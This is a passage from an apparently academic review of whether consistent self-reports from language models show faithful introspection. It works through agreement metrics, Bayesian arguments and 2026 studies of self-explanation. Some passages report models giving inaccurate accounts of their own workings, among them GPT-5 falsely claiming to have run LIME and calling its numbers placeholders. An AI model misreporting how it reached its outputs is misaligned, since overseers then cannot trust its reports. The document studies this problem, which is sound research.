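Retrying catches code that fails to run, but not code that runs and implements the stated rule incorrectly. In Jhaveri and colleagues' dataset, the code for the rule "mixed signs" checks whether one or two of the three numbers are negative. It labels (−5, 0, −3) True because exactly two are negative. Someone who takes "mixed signs" to mean at least one positive and one negative number would label it False.

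Vague rules are even harder to turn into code. Code for "mentions an animal" needs a list of animals, and the programmer must decide whether to include ambiguous words such as "mouse" and "crane". A language model could instead apply the stated rule to each probe, but this reintroduces the errors of a judge.

The results also depend on which probes the experimenter draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of this kind when language models described features, which are patterns of activity inside another model. A second language model used each description to predict where the feature would be active, and its accuracy became the description's score. The researchers measured how stable the scores were with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means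 that each feature keeps roughly the same score. For one scoring method, the value was 0.86 and 0.93 on the two models studied when only the wording of the description changed, but close to zero when the researchers drew new random examples.

Average scores were mostly steady even when the scores of individual features changed greatly. Embedding similarity between descriptions also stayed high, so it did not reveal these changes. The researchers used the same scoring model in all these experiments, and changing it could have added more variation.

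The consistency test should compare all the stated rules on the same probes, then repeat the comparison on a fresh set. If a rule's score changes a lot between the two sets, the sets are too small or too uneven.

### Scoring ten articulations

Suppose an experimenter uses five elicitation prompts and takes two samples from each. Six of the ten stated rules are that the input contains "lizard" (L), three are that it mentions an animal (M), and one is that it starts with "lizard" (S). Grouped by prompt, they are LL, LL, LL, MM and MS. For now, assume the judge correctly treats L, M and S as three different rules.

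*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs in which both articulations state the same rule. If there are n articulations and group g contains n(g) of them, it is

A = Σ n(g)(n(g) − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If ten articulations fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, with each group stating the same rule, the proportion of matching pairs is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0)/(10×9) = 0.40, or 18 of the 45 pairs. This proportion estimates the probability that two randomly chosen articulations will match.

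The *share of the most common rule* is 6/10, or 0.60. This score is the easiest to explain, but it doesn't show whether the other four articulations agree with each other.

*Entropy* measures how widely the articulations spread over the groups. If p(g) is the share of articulations in group g, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g).

The groups of six, three and one contribute 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits, so the entropy is about 1.30 bits. This is the same spread as about two and a half equally common rules, because 2 to the power of 1.30 is about 2.5. The entropy would be zero if all ten articulations matched and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

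Farquhar and colleagues call this quantity *semantic entropy*. Their main version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences in it. Many providers don't reveal those probabilities, so the researchers also tested a version that uses counts, like the one here, and found that it worked about as well. They used ten samples for most questions. With so few, the count-based score tends to be too low, because rare rules may not appear at all.

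The scores can rank the same sets of articulations differently:

| Sizes of the groups | Share of commonest rule | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.77 |

The most common rule has the same share in three of these cases, but a model that alternates between two rules behaves differently from one that often states one rule and otherwise answers at random. Entropy separates these cases most clearly. The advantage of pairwise agreement is that the experimenter can calculate it separately for pairs from the same prompt and pairs from different prompts.

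In the lizard example, each of the five prompts supplies one pair. Four of these pairs match, so agreement within prompts is 0.80. Of the 40 pairs from different prompts, 14 match, so agreement between prompts is 0.35. The overall figure of 0.40 doesn't show that the model usually repeats its rule under the same wording and often changes it under another. However, five pairs are not much evidence. Randomly assigning the same ten articulations to the five prompts, two to each, would produce four matching pairs about once in 21 tries.

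To measure agreement within prompts, Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 rules that the small model Qwen3-8B had stated during its games and sampled each statement ten more times from the same point in the conversation. On average, 81.6% of the new statements agreed with the original, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement could be lower in fresh contexts, because the conversations could include the model's own earlier guesses. The researchers did not vary the wording of the request, so their result corresponds to the 0.80 in the example, and they have no figure corresponding to the 0.35.

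### Correcting for chance

Some agreement would occur by chance, and the standard correction is *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)),

where p(o) is the observed agreement and p(e) is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Young's results show why agreement between classifiers should be corrected for chance. For hints that appealed to a wish to agree, two of the classifiers gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. But one accepted 97.3% of the cases and the other 53.9%, so independent verdicts at those rates would agree 53.7% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.06. The highest kappa for any kind of hint was 0.42.

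The correction also matters when comparing rules on probes, because two rules that rarely return True will agree on most inputs. Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a statistical model that also inferred rules. For "circle and blue", the statistical model's best rule was "larger than itself", which no object can satisfy. That rule still matched 91% of the labels because 91% of them were False, but its kappa is zero.

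Chance agreement among articulations is harder to define, because there is no fixed list of possible rules. Estimating it from the frequencies of L, M and S would always give a corrected score of zero, because two random draws from the ten articulations match 40% of the time, which is exactly the pairwise agreement.

The control with shuffled labels gives a better baseline. Suppose the same prompts produce a pairwise agreement of 0.20 when the labels are shuffled. The corrected score in the lizard example is then (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25. If the shuffled labels also produce an agreement of 0.40, the corrected score is zero, which means the real labels have added nothing to the agreement.

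This baseline also fails if the model answers "no rule" every time the labels are random. Agreement in the control is then 1, which makes the formula's denominator zero, even though "no rule" is the right answer. The experimenter should therefore also report how often rules stated in the real condition match those stated in the control. If the control always gives "no rule" and the real condition usually gives "contains 'lizard'", the labels clearly affect the rule the model gives.

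### How the standard changes the score

Errors by the judge change pairwise agreement in a predictable way. Let r be the share of matching pairs that the judge wrongly rejects and f the share of different pairs that it wrongly accepts. The measured agreement is then

A(measured) = A(1 − r) + (1 − A)f.

If the true agreement is 0.40, a judge with a 1% error rate in both directions gives a measured agreement of 0.402. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of matching pairs but accepts 20% of different ones gives about 0.51. An experimenter who has estimated both error rates from a hand-checked sample can use them to calculate the true agreement from the measured one.

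This correction works best for averages over many rules. For a single rule, one mistaken decision can affect many pairs. If the judge treats L and M as the same, all 18 pairs of an L and an M articulation count as matches, and agreement in the lizard example rises from 0.40 to 0.80. If two of the six L articulations add "in lower case" and the judge treats that as a separate rule, agreement falls from 0.40 to 0.22.

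Comparing the rules by their labels on probes gives different figures again. Suppose that 20 of 100 probes contain "lizard", four of them as the first word, and that another 15 contain a different animal but not "lizard". L and M disagree on those 15 and agree on the other 85. L and S agree on 84, and M and S on 69. The average agreement over all 45 pairs of articulations is 0.90, compared with 0.40 when only identical rules count as a match.

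Raw agreement is almost the same for L and M as for L and S, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.63 for the first pair and only 0.29 for the second. S labels just four probes True, so much of its agreement with L comes from lists that contain no lizard.

If none of the 100 probes contains another animal, L and M agree on all of them. The ten articulations then fall into groups of nine and one, with a pairwise agreement of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. The model's sentences are the same in both cases, and M is still broader than L. An experimenter who wants to count L and M separately must choose probes with the rival rules in mind, including lists with other animals.

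## The argument from agreement to faithfulness

Suppose a model gives ten articulations, and all ten give the rule that the input contains "card". An experimenter who concludes that the model really does label lists by looking for "card" is relying on this argument:

1. The model labels inputs by one stable rule.
2. It can access that rule when someone asks for it.
3. Rewording the question doesn't change the rule.
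4. A faithful reporter would therefore give the same rule every time.
5. The articulations agree.
6. So they are probably faithful.

The assumptions about the model may be false. Even if they are true, they imply only that a faithful model would state the same rules across prompts. An unfaithful model might do the same, so consistency is good evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful models are unlikely to show it.

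### What the argument assumes about the model

*MIRAGE* found that models often label new cases by their similarity to particular examples. A model that does this has no single rule to report. It could consistently state the rule as "contains 'card'" and still be wrong, because a faithful answer would mention the examples.

An experimenter can check whether a model follows a single rule by fitting one to its behaviour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, models chose between options such as two hotels on behalf of fictional characters. The researchers defined each character's tastes as five numerical weights on attributes such as room size and noise. They then inferred the weights each model used from its choices. For their main comparison, they kept only models whose inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.9 or higher.

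The same experiment suggests why a model may follow a rule that it can't yet report. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on choices alone, then asked it in a separate context how heavily it weighed each attribute. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but with its reported weights at only 0.25. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, and the model's preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. The researchers speculate that a model can put a preference into words only if the network stores it early enough for its existing language machinery to use. In support of this idea, they found that the smaller Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

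The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether other kinds of self-knowledge involve *privileged access*, meaning information models have about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. One model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another study, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

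Rewording the question may also change the rule the model uses. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that a model's internal states may differ between contexts, so two contradictory reports could each be true in its own context. A model may label examples differently when it also has to explain itself, as Javadov and colleagues found with film genres. Its explanations could then agree with each other but describe a rule it doesn't use when it labels without explaining.

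Even the length of a prompt can affect a model's report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) inserted concepts into a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported far fewer injections in early layers when a longer prompt presented the conversation as another model's. The researchers first took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But when they wrote similarly long prompts about the model itself, the reports were about as rare, so length probably explained the difference. Elicitation prompts should therefore be of similar length, unless the experiment is testing the effect of length.

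Even a model that reports its rule faithfully won't always give the same answer. Random sampling occasionally causes errors, and a model whose rule has two conditions may mention only one of them in a short answer. The calculation below therefore assumes that a faithful model's answers agree 90% of the time.

### How much agreement should count

Let F mean that the model reports its rule faithfully, U that it doesn't, and A that its articulations agree. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of faithfulness after agreement:

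P(F | A) = P(A | F)P(F) / [P(A | F)P(F) + P(A | U)P(U)].

Suppose the experimenter starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model is faithful, and that faithful reporters' stated rules agree across prompts 90% of the time. If unfaithful reporters' rules agree 70% of the time, observing agreement raises the probability of faithfulness only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56. If their rules agree only 20% of the time, it rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

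| How often unfaithful reporters agree | Result from a starting probability of 0.5 | Result from a starting probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If an unfaithful model's stated rules agree across prompts as often as a faithful model's do, agreement is no evidence of faithfulness. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability that the model is faithful, and 0.5 would be far too high for a model like the fine-tuned GPT-3, which did not state a rule correctly in any of 200 attempts.

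Nobody has measured how often models state the same free-form rule across prompts when that rule is unfaithful, but a study of factual questions suggests that this could be common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error *self-consistent* if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model is therefore more likely to repeat its answer when it is wrong. If stated rules follow the same pattern, agreement will become weaker evidence of faithfulness as models improve.

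Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating varying errors from correct answers, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, since a measure of disagreement can't flag an answer that never varies.

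The control with shuffled labels gives a rough estimate of how often unfaithful reporters agree, but the estimate is probably too low. A model can repeat a stock answer whether the labels are shuffled or real, but it can work out a rule from the examples only when the labels are real.

### Ten articulations are not ten witnesses

Ten matching articulations are stronger evidence of faithfulness than one only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose each articulation has a 90% chance of naming "card" if the model is faithful and a 70% chance if it isn't. If the ten were independent, the chance of all ten naming "card" would be 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for a faithful model and 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 for an unfaithful one. That ratio of about 12 to 1 would raise the probability that the model is faithful from 0.5 to 0.93. But if a single cause determines all ten answers, the first articulation contains all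 the evidence, and the probability rises only to 0.56.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two articulations, then n articulations are worth about as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones for estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.5, ten articulations are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than two.

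Varying the prompts helps only if it changes whatever is causing the agreement. Resampling and paraphrasing leave the labelled examples and the model's weights unchanged, so a cause in either will affect every stated rule.

A different model can often provide an independent check on factual answers. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But for a stated rule, agreement from another model can weaken the argument for faithfulness. If the second model sees the same labelled lists and also answers "contains 'card'", the first could have given that answer without any information about itself.

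### Other causes of agreement

**The examples may reveal the rule.** As with the free-form question in ArticulateRules, a model can answer by guessing from the examples, and its guesses will tend to agree because every prompt contains the same ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a similar problem in experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters had calculated from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted these labels at least as well as the models did. In a related version, Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the inputs, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. To rule out guessing as the reason that stated rules agree,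 an experimenter needs a case in which the examples alone don't give away the answer. Testing a fine-tuned model with no examples in the prompt avoids most of the problem.

A model may state the same rule across prompts because that rule is the most likely continuation. If it gives "the input contains a certain word" a probability of 95% for every puzzle about labelled lists, two samples will match at least 90% of the time. A control prompt without labelled examples can reveal this. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data similarly cause some self-consistent errors.

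**Training may have taught the model a stock self-description.** Perez and Long discuss reports of feelings, which a model can copy from human writing or from texts about AI. Feedback from human raters can also favour particular reports. For instance, training a romantic chatbot to appeal to its users could reward claims of emotion. A model that classifies text could learn in the same way to answer that it "considers the overall meaning", whatever it actually does. It would probably give this answer however the question was worded, because it would have learned to do so across many different wordings.

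**All the prompts may share a cue.** *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) shows how strong a shared cue can be. The study gave five reasoning models the same medical calculations. Pairs of models gave the same answer about 25% of the time at baseline, and up to 66% of the time when both received the same written reasoning, with explicit statements of the answer removed. Average accuracy with shared reasoning never exceeded 40%, so in the 66% condition at least a quarter of the pairs agreed on a wrong answer. The shared cue in a consistency test may be less obvious. All four example prompts for the "card" rule ask for one sentence, which favours a rule with a single short condition. A model that weighs several features would have to leave most of them out, and it might leave out the same ones every time.

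### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish between a test's reliability and its validity, which are easy to confuse in the argument from agreement. *Reliability* is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows half the true weight is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

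*Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* gives the standard definition of reliability. Each observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error, and reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. This definition requires scores for many cases. Suppose a model reports the same weights for every character, apart from small random differences. Its reports about any one character agree closely, but their reliability is zero, because none of the variation reflects a difference between characters. An experimenter who tests only one rule can't detect this, so a consistency test should include several rules.

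Low reliability limits how well a measure can match anything else. Let x be the weight a model reports for an attribute and y the weight its choices imply. If their reliabilities are r_xx and r_yy, Spearman's attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* discusses, gives the observed correlation as

r_xy = r_true √(r_xx · r_yy),

where r_true is the correlation between the true scores. Since r_true can't be greater than 1 or less than −1,

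|r_xy| ≤ √(r_xx · r_yy).

If the reports have a reliability of 0.6 and the weights inferred from choices have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation between them can't exceed 0.69, even for a perfectly faithful model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* averaged 24 reports for each character. If the errors were independent, averaging that many would raise their reliability to 0.97 and the limit on the correlation to 0.88. Averaging reduces only random error, so if a model systematically reports the wrong weights, the average will be wrong too.

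The limit also depends on which estimate of reliability the researcher uses. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a review of research on attractiveness ratings, found an average correlation of 0.70. The formula corrects this to 0.96 if both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.73, but only to 0.83 if their reliability is 0.84. A researcher studying a model's reports has a similar choice, because repeated answers to one prompt may be more reliable than answers to different prompts.

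The formula assumes that errors are random and uncorrelated with the true scores or with errors in the other measure. If a model makes a choice and reports its weights in the same reply, one error can affect both, and the observed correlation can then exceed the limit.

"True score" is a misleading name, because it means the part of a score that would recur if someone repeated the test, whether or not that part is correct. *Part II*, a paper on a common estimate of reliability called Cronbach's alpha, notes that classical test theory divides a score only into a true score and random error, although unintended influences can also affect an answer. If a cue in every prompt pushes the model's reports in the same direction, the theory can count the cue's effect as part of the true score.

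Variance and correlation don't apply directly to rules stated in free text, because rules such as "contains 'lizard'" and "mentions an animal" can't be averaged or subtracted. But a similar limit holds. If a model follows one rule, and only one group of its articulations states that rule, the share of faithful articulations can't exceed the share in the largest group. When ten articulations fall into groups of six, three and one, at most six are faithful. If A is the pairwise agreement, the faithful share in the long run can't exceed √A, because two faithful articulations always match. An agreement of 0.40 therefore allows a faithful share of at most 0.63. An agreement of 1 allows any share from zero to one.

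### The case for consistency

Perez and Long treat consistency as one of several ways to check a model's reports about pain, desires and consciousness. They consider such reports from 2023 models unreliable, and they propose training models on questions about themselves to which researchers know the answers. If a trained model then answers "No" to "Can you feel pain?" and "Yes" to "Are you able to feel pain?", or if its answer changes from one sample to the next, its answers are poor evidence of whether it feels pain.

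So far, consistency only prevents a report from losing its value. But Perez and Long also argue that when many variants of a model agree, each variant's report is more credible. The variants could differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data or small details of their design. A report also gains credibility if the model keeps giving it despite contrary evidence, either in the prompt or in further training. Perez and Long compare this to a person who has just stubbed a toe and still believes in the pain after hearing an argument that people feel none.

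These checks help to the extent that unfaithful reporters fail them. Changing the random starting weights can expose a report that depends on an accident of training. It is unlikely to expose a stock self-description, because every variant trained on the same text could learn it. Such a description might also survive contrary evidence. Perez and Long therefore suggest a control model trained on similar questions that don't require self-knowledge, such as questions about average accuracy on a mathematics exam instead of the model's own accuracy. If the model trained on questions about itself gives a report much more often than the control does, the difference is evidence that self-knowledge contributes to the report.

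Stated classification rules are easier to test than reports of pain, because an experimenter can compare a rule with the model's labels. Doing this for many rules would show how often consistent reports are wrong, a rate needed for the Bayesian calculation.

### The objection that output tests can't measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many published tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. These tests typically edit a model's input or its reasoning and check whether its answer and explanation are still consistent. They accept that a faithful model should pass, but a model could also pass while producing its answers and explanations by different internal processes, perhaps without any shared weights. They compare output tests to a police interrogation, in which a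 suspect's story may hold up for hours before it breaks down, whereas a test of a model's internal workings would be more like a lie detector.

They also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. On one task, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations rated as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of this spread is unsurprising, because the tests examined two kinds of explanation, written before or after the answer. But on the same task, GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others because it hardly reacted to the edits. If a test counts an unchanged answer as a sign of faithfulness, a model that ignores the edits will get a perfect score.

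The objection applies even more strongly to articulation consistency, which compares explanations only with each other. The tests that Parcalabescu and Frank criticise at least compare an explanation with the model's behaviour.

One reply is to define faithfulness by behaviour, as Sherburn and colleagues do. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) takes a similar approach. One of its tests adapts the self-consistency check of Madsen and colleagues by editing the model's explanation instead of the original input. By this definition, output tests can measure faithfulness, but they can't show which internal process produced the answer.

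Le and colleagues accept that output tests can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, but they still consider self-consistency worth measuring because it shows how a model behaves and doesn't require access to the model's internals. They also found a flaw in the existing tests that better design could fix. In datasets that another team had built for such tests, more than half of the edits to the models' reasoning were too weak to justify a different answer, so a model that rightly ignored them would look inconsistent. Weak variations have the opposite effect in a test of articulation consistency, where a model that faces only trivial rewordings will look more consistent than it is.

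Parcalabescu and Frank show that agreement can't prove faithfulness, but the Bayesian calculation suggests that it can still make faithfulness more probable. Whether it does so by much depends on how often unfaithful reporters agree, and Parcalabescu and Frank's argument doesn't establish that rate.

Researchers can also examine the model's internals, as Parcalabescu and Frank recommend. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Since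 this measure ignores the content of the reports, a model can't raise its score by repeating the same answer.

The scores of the two groups overlapped, however, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model is faithful. Some accurate reporters had low scores, and the researchers suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports by a process unconnected to its choices. Its reports could agree with each other and with its behaviour without describing how it decides.

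## How stable self-reports compare with measured behaviour

Researchers can also test self-reports by comparing them with what the model does, without looking inside it. Three studies from 2026 made parts of this comparison. The models named the attribute that decided a choice, ranked the three features that most influenced an output, or described their policy on harmful requests. None of the studies asked a model to state a learned classification rule in its own words.

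### Which attribute decided the choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. Other problems concerned public policies and software. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

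The model was asked for the deciding attribute in two ways. In the direct method, it chose an option and named the most important attribute in the same line, for instance "A. Safety." In the scoring method, the same model saw the problem in a fresh context and rated how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, without choosing an option. The highest-rated attribute on which the options differed counted as its answer.

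To estimate which attribute actually mattered, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems per theme. It has the form

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β(f)d(f),

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d(f) is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f (from −2 to 2), and β(f) is the weight of that attribute. Each product β(f)d(f) is the attribute's contribution to the choice. The *driver* is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

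Suppose β₀ is zero and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability, one level worse on safety and equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.5 from efficacy, 1.2 from durability, −1.0 from safety and 0 from adherence. They add up to 1.7, which gives A an 85% chance of being chosen. Efficacy contributes the most, slightly more than durability.

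On 100 new problems per theme, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all the attributes equally. The models directly named the driver 61.0% of the time and gave it the highest score 61.3% of the time. The rate of directly naming the driver ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on the software theme without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on the policy theme with extended reasoning.

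The 25% expected from guessing among four attributes is too low a baseline, because a model can usually see which attributes favour its chosen option. If the three levels were equally likely, each option would be better on exactly one attribute in 24% of problems, and a model that named its chosen option's only advantage would automatically match the driver. Across all problems where the regression predicted the choice correctly, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver about 60% of the time or more. The models matched it at most 76% of the time in those problems. When the researchers replaced durability with a plainly irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers.

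### Twelve answers to each problem

Each test problem appeared in four versions, covering two orders of the attributes and both ways of labelling the options A and B. Each model answered every version three times, giving twelve answers, or 66 pairs, per problem. Freedman and Toni measured how often the answers in a pair agreed, and how often the most common answer matched the driver. They repeated the experiment with two models and a harder problem, in which a hospital chose between cybersecurity plans with six attributes.

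| Problems | Agreement, direct | Agreement, scoring | Match with driver, direct | Match with driver, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, policy and software, all models | 0.624 | 0.687 | 0.572 | 0.564 |
| Hospital, GPT-5-mini | 0.616 | 0.677 | 0.640 | 0.560 |
| Hospital, Qwen3-14B | 0.615 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.340 |

In the main experiment, the scoring method gave more reproducible answers, but they were no closer to the driver. On the hospital problem, GPT-5-mini's scores were also more reproducible but matched the driver less often. For Qwen3-14B, the scoring method was worse on both measures. The reproducibility gap in the main experiment is uncertain because the two 95% intervals, 0.570 to 0.678 and 0.653 to 0.725, overlap slightly.

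Some of that gap may come from changes in the choice. A model that picks drug A in one version and drug B in another has good reason to name different attributes, because an advantage of A can't explain a choice of B. The models' choices agreed in only 73.3% of pairs. If they always named an advantage of the option they had chosen, the named attributes agreed in about 85% of the pairs where the choice was the same (0.624/0.733). The scoring method didn't require a choice, so it avoided this source of variation. An articulated rule should also stay the same when the labels differ, because it describes how the model labels all inputs.

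The twelve versions varied the order and labels of the information but kept the wording of the request the same, so the agreement figures don't show how the models would have responded to a paraphrased request.

Near-ties account for many of the mismatches between named attributes and drivers. Freedman and Toni divided the problems into quarters by the gap between the two largest contributions towards the model's choice. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the directly named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases, and the highest-scored attribute differed in 55.3%. These figures fell to 11.0% and 18.8% in the quarter with the largest gaps. Part of this fall is expected, because the gap is usually large when the chosen option has only one advantage, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

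Near-ties probably also make a model's answers less stable. If so, the attributes a model names consistently would be more accurate than those it names inconsistently, even if switching to a more consistent method didn't improve accuracy. Freedman and Toni compared average results for the two methods, so their figures don't show whether accuracy was higher on problems where the twelve answers agreed.

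The regression could have identified the wrong driver, so the researchers checked it by changing the problems. They used 314 cases, from three combinations of model and theme, in which the attribute the model named directly was not the driver. Removing the driver from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options instead gave figures of 59.6% and 30.6%. This is good evidence that the driver usually mattered more than the named attribute. It is weaker evidence that the named attribute mattered at all, since some choices would have changed anyway if the model had been sampled again.

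### What fixed names do to stability

Pawar and colleagues tested reports that were closer to free text. In one task, a model read a client's profile with 18 fields, such as age and investible assets, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained an ordinary request and three or four risky passages of different kinds, such as profanity or a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training). After each decision, the model ranked the three features that had influenced it most.

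Before the main experiment, the researchers compared 13 formats for requesting this ranking. The formats used numbers, letters or bullets, and their tone was neutral, assertive, Socratic or analytical. Some required sections, step-by-step reasoning or structured data (JSON), and some included a statement that the model's answer would be evaluated. Twelve formats let the model describe the features in its own words, and the other required it to choose names from a fixed list.

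The study measured instability as the share of the three positions whose text changed when the model received the same input again. Compared with a matching prompt that allowed free wording, fixed names reduced instability from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk task. But under free wording, a switch from "investible assets" to "the client's wealth" would count as a change, and the study doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing such paraphrases and how much, if any, came from a real gain in stability.

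Even with fixed names and a temperature of zero, almost a quarter of the positions changed. The instability may be less serious than this suggests, because swapping two features changes two of the three positions. A swap in slightly over a third of the answers would be enough to produce this figure.

These numbers come from comparing repeated answers to one prompt, so they don't show whether an assertive prompt and a neutral one would have produced the same three features.

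Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared different prompts in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*. Models decided whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing, and scored how much each field had contributed to the decision. One prompt simply asked for the decision and scores, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another included ten worked examples with explanations. The researchers compared the resulting field rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of fields is in the same order and 0 when half are. The average for GPT-5 was about 0.6, meaning about 80% of pairs were in the same order. For Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was often between 0 and 0.5. The worked examples could have taught the models a way of explaining, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

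GPT-5 also gave the most faithful rankings of the three models, measured by how much the decisions deteriorated when the top-ranked fields were removed. Consistency and faithfulness were associated here, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model 20 times, about different pairs of records, how it had calculated its scores. The models answered in free text, so these answers are the closest of all these self-reports to a stated rule. GPT-5's most common account was false. It claimed to have run LIME, a published method that tests a model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. In several answers it said that its numbers were placeholders. Claude described the same simple comparison of fields all 20 times, but the researchers didn't test whether it had followed that procedure. Llama's accounts varied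 widely, even within one set of records.

### Necessary and sufficient features

To find out whether the three features a model ranked had really influenced its decision, Pawar and colleagues calculated two scores for each feature. *Necessity* is how often the decision changes when only that feature changes:

N(f) = (trials in which the decision changed) / (valid trials with f changed).

*Sufficiency* is how often the decision stays the same when that feature remains and the other changeable information disappears:

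S(f) = (trials in which the decision stayed the same) / (valid trials with only f kept).

The list of advisors and the ordinary part of each prompt always remained, and each score was based on three trials.

A feature can score high on a measure of necessity and zero on a measure of sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose a model labels a list True if it contains "card" or "dog", and the list contains both. Replacing only one of them leaves the label unchanged, so neither word is necessary, but each is sufficient. If the rule required both words, each would be necessary and neither sufficient. In either case, a model that correctly named both words would look unfaithful on one of the measures.

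The study compared eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, counting each reasoning setting of GPT-5.4 as a separate model. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between a model's ranking and the scores, where 1 means both put the features in the same order. It also shows how often an uncited feature scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the three cited ones.

| Task | Score | Correlation with stated ranking | Uncited feature scored higher |
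|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Necessity | 0.349 | 57.6% |
| Advisor | Sufficiency | 0.354 | 58.1% |
| Risk | Necessity | 0.431 | 25.8% |
| Risk | Sufficiency | 0.580 | 8.9% |

The averages hide large differences between models. In the risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The prompt had told the models to consider both whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether the feature alone would determine it, although one ranking can't always satisfy both criteria.

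Correlations this low don't necessarily mean the rankings were poor. With three trials, a feature's score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are common. If two of the three cited features tie, the highest possible correlation is 0.87. The researchers excluded a response only when all three features tied.

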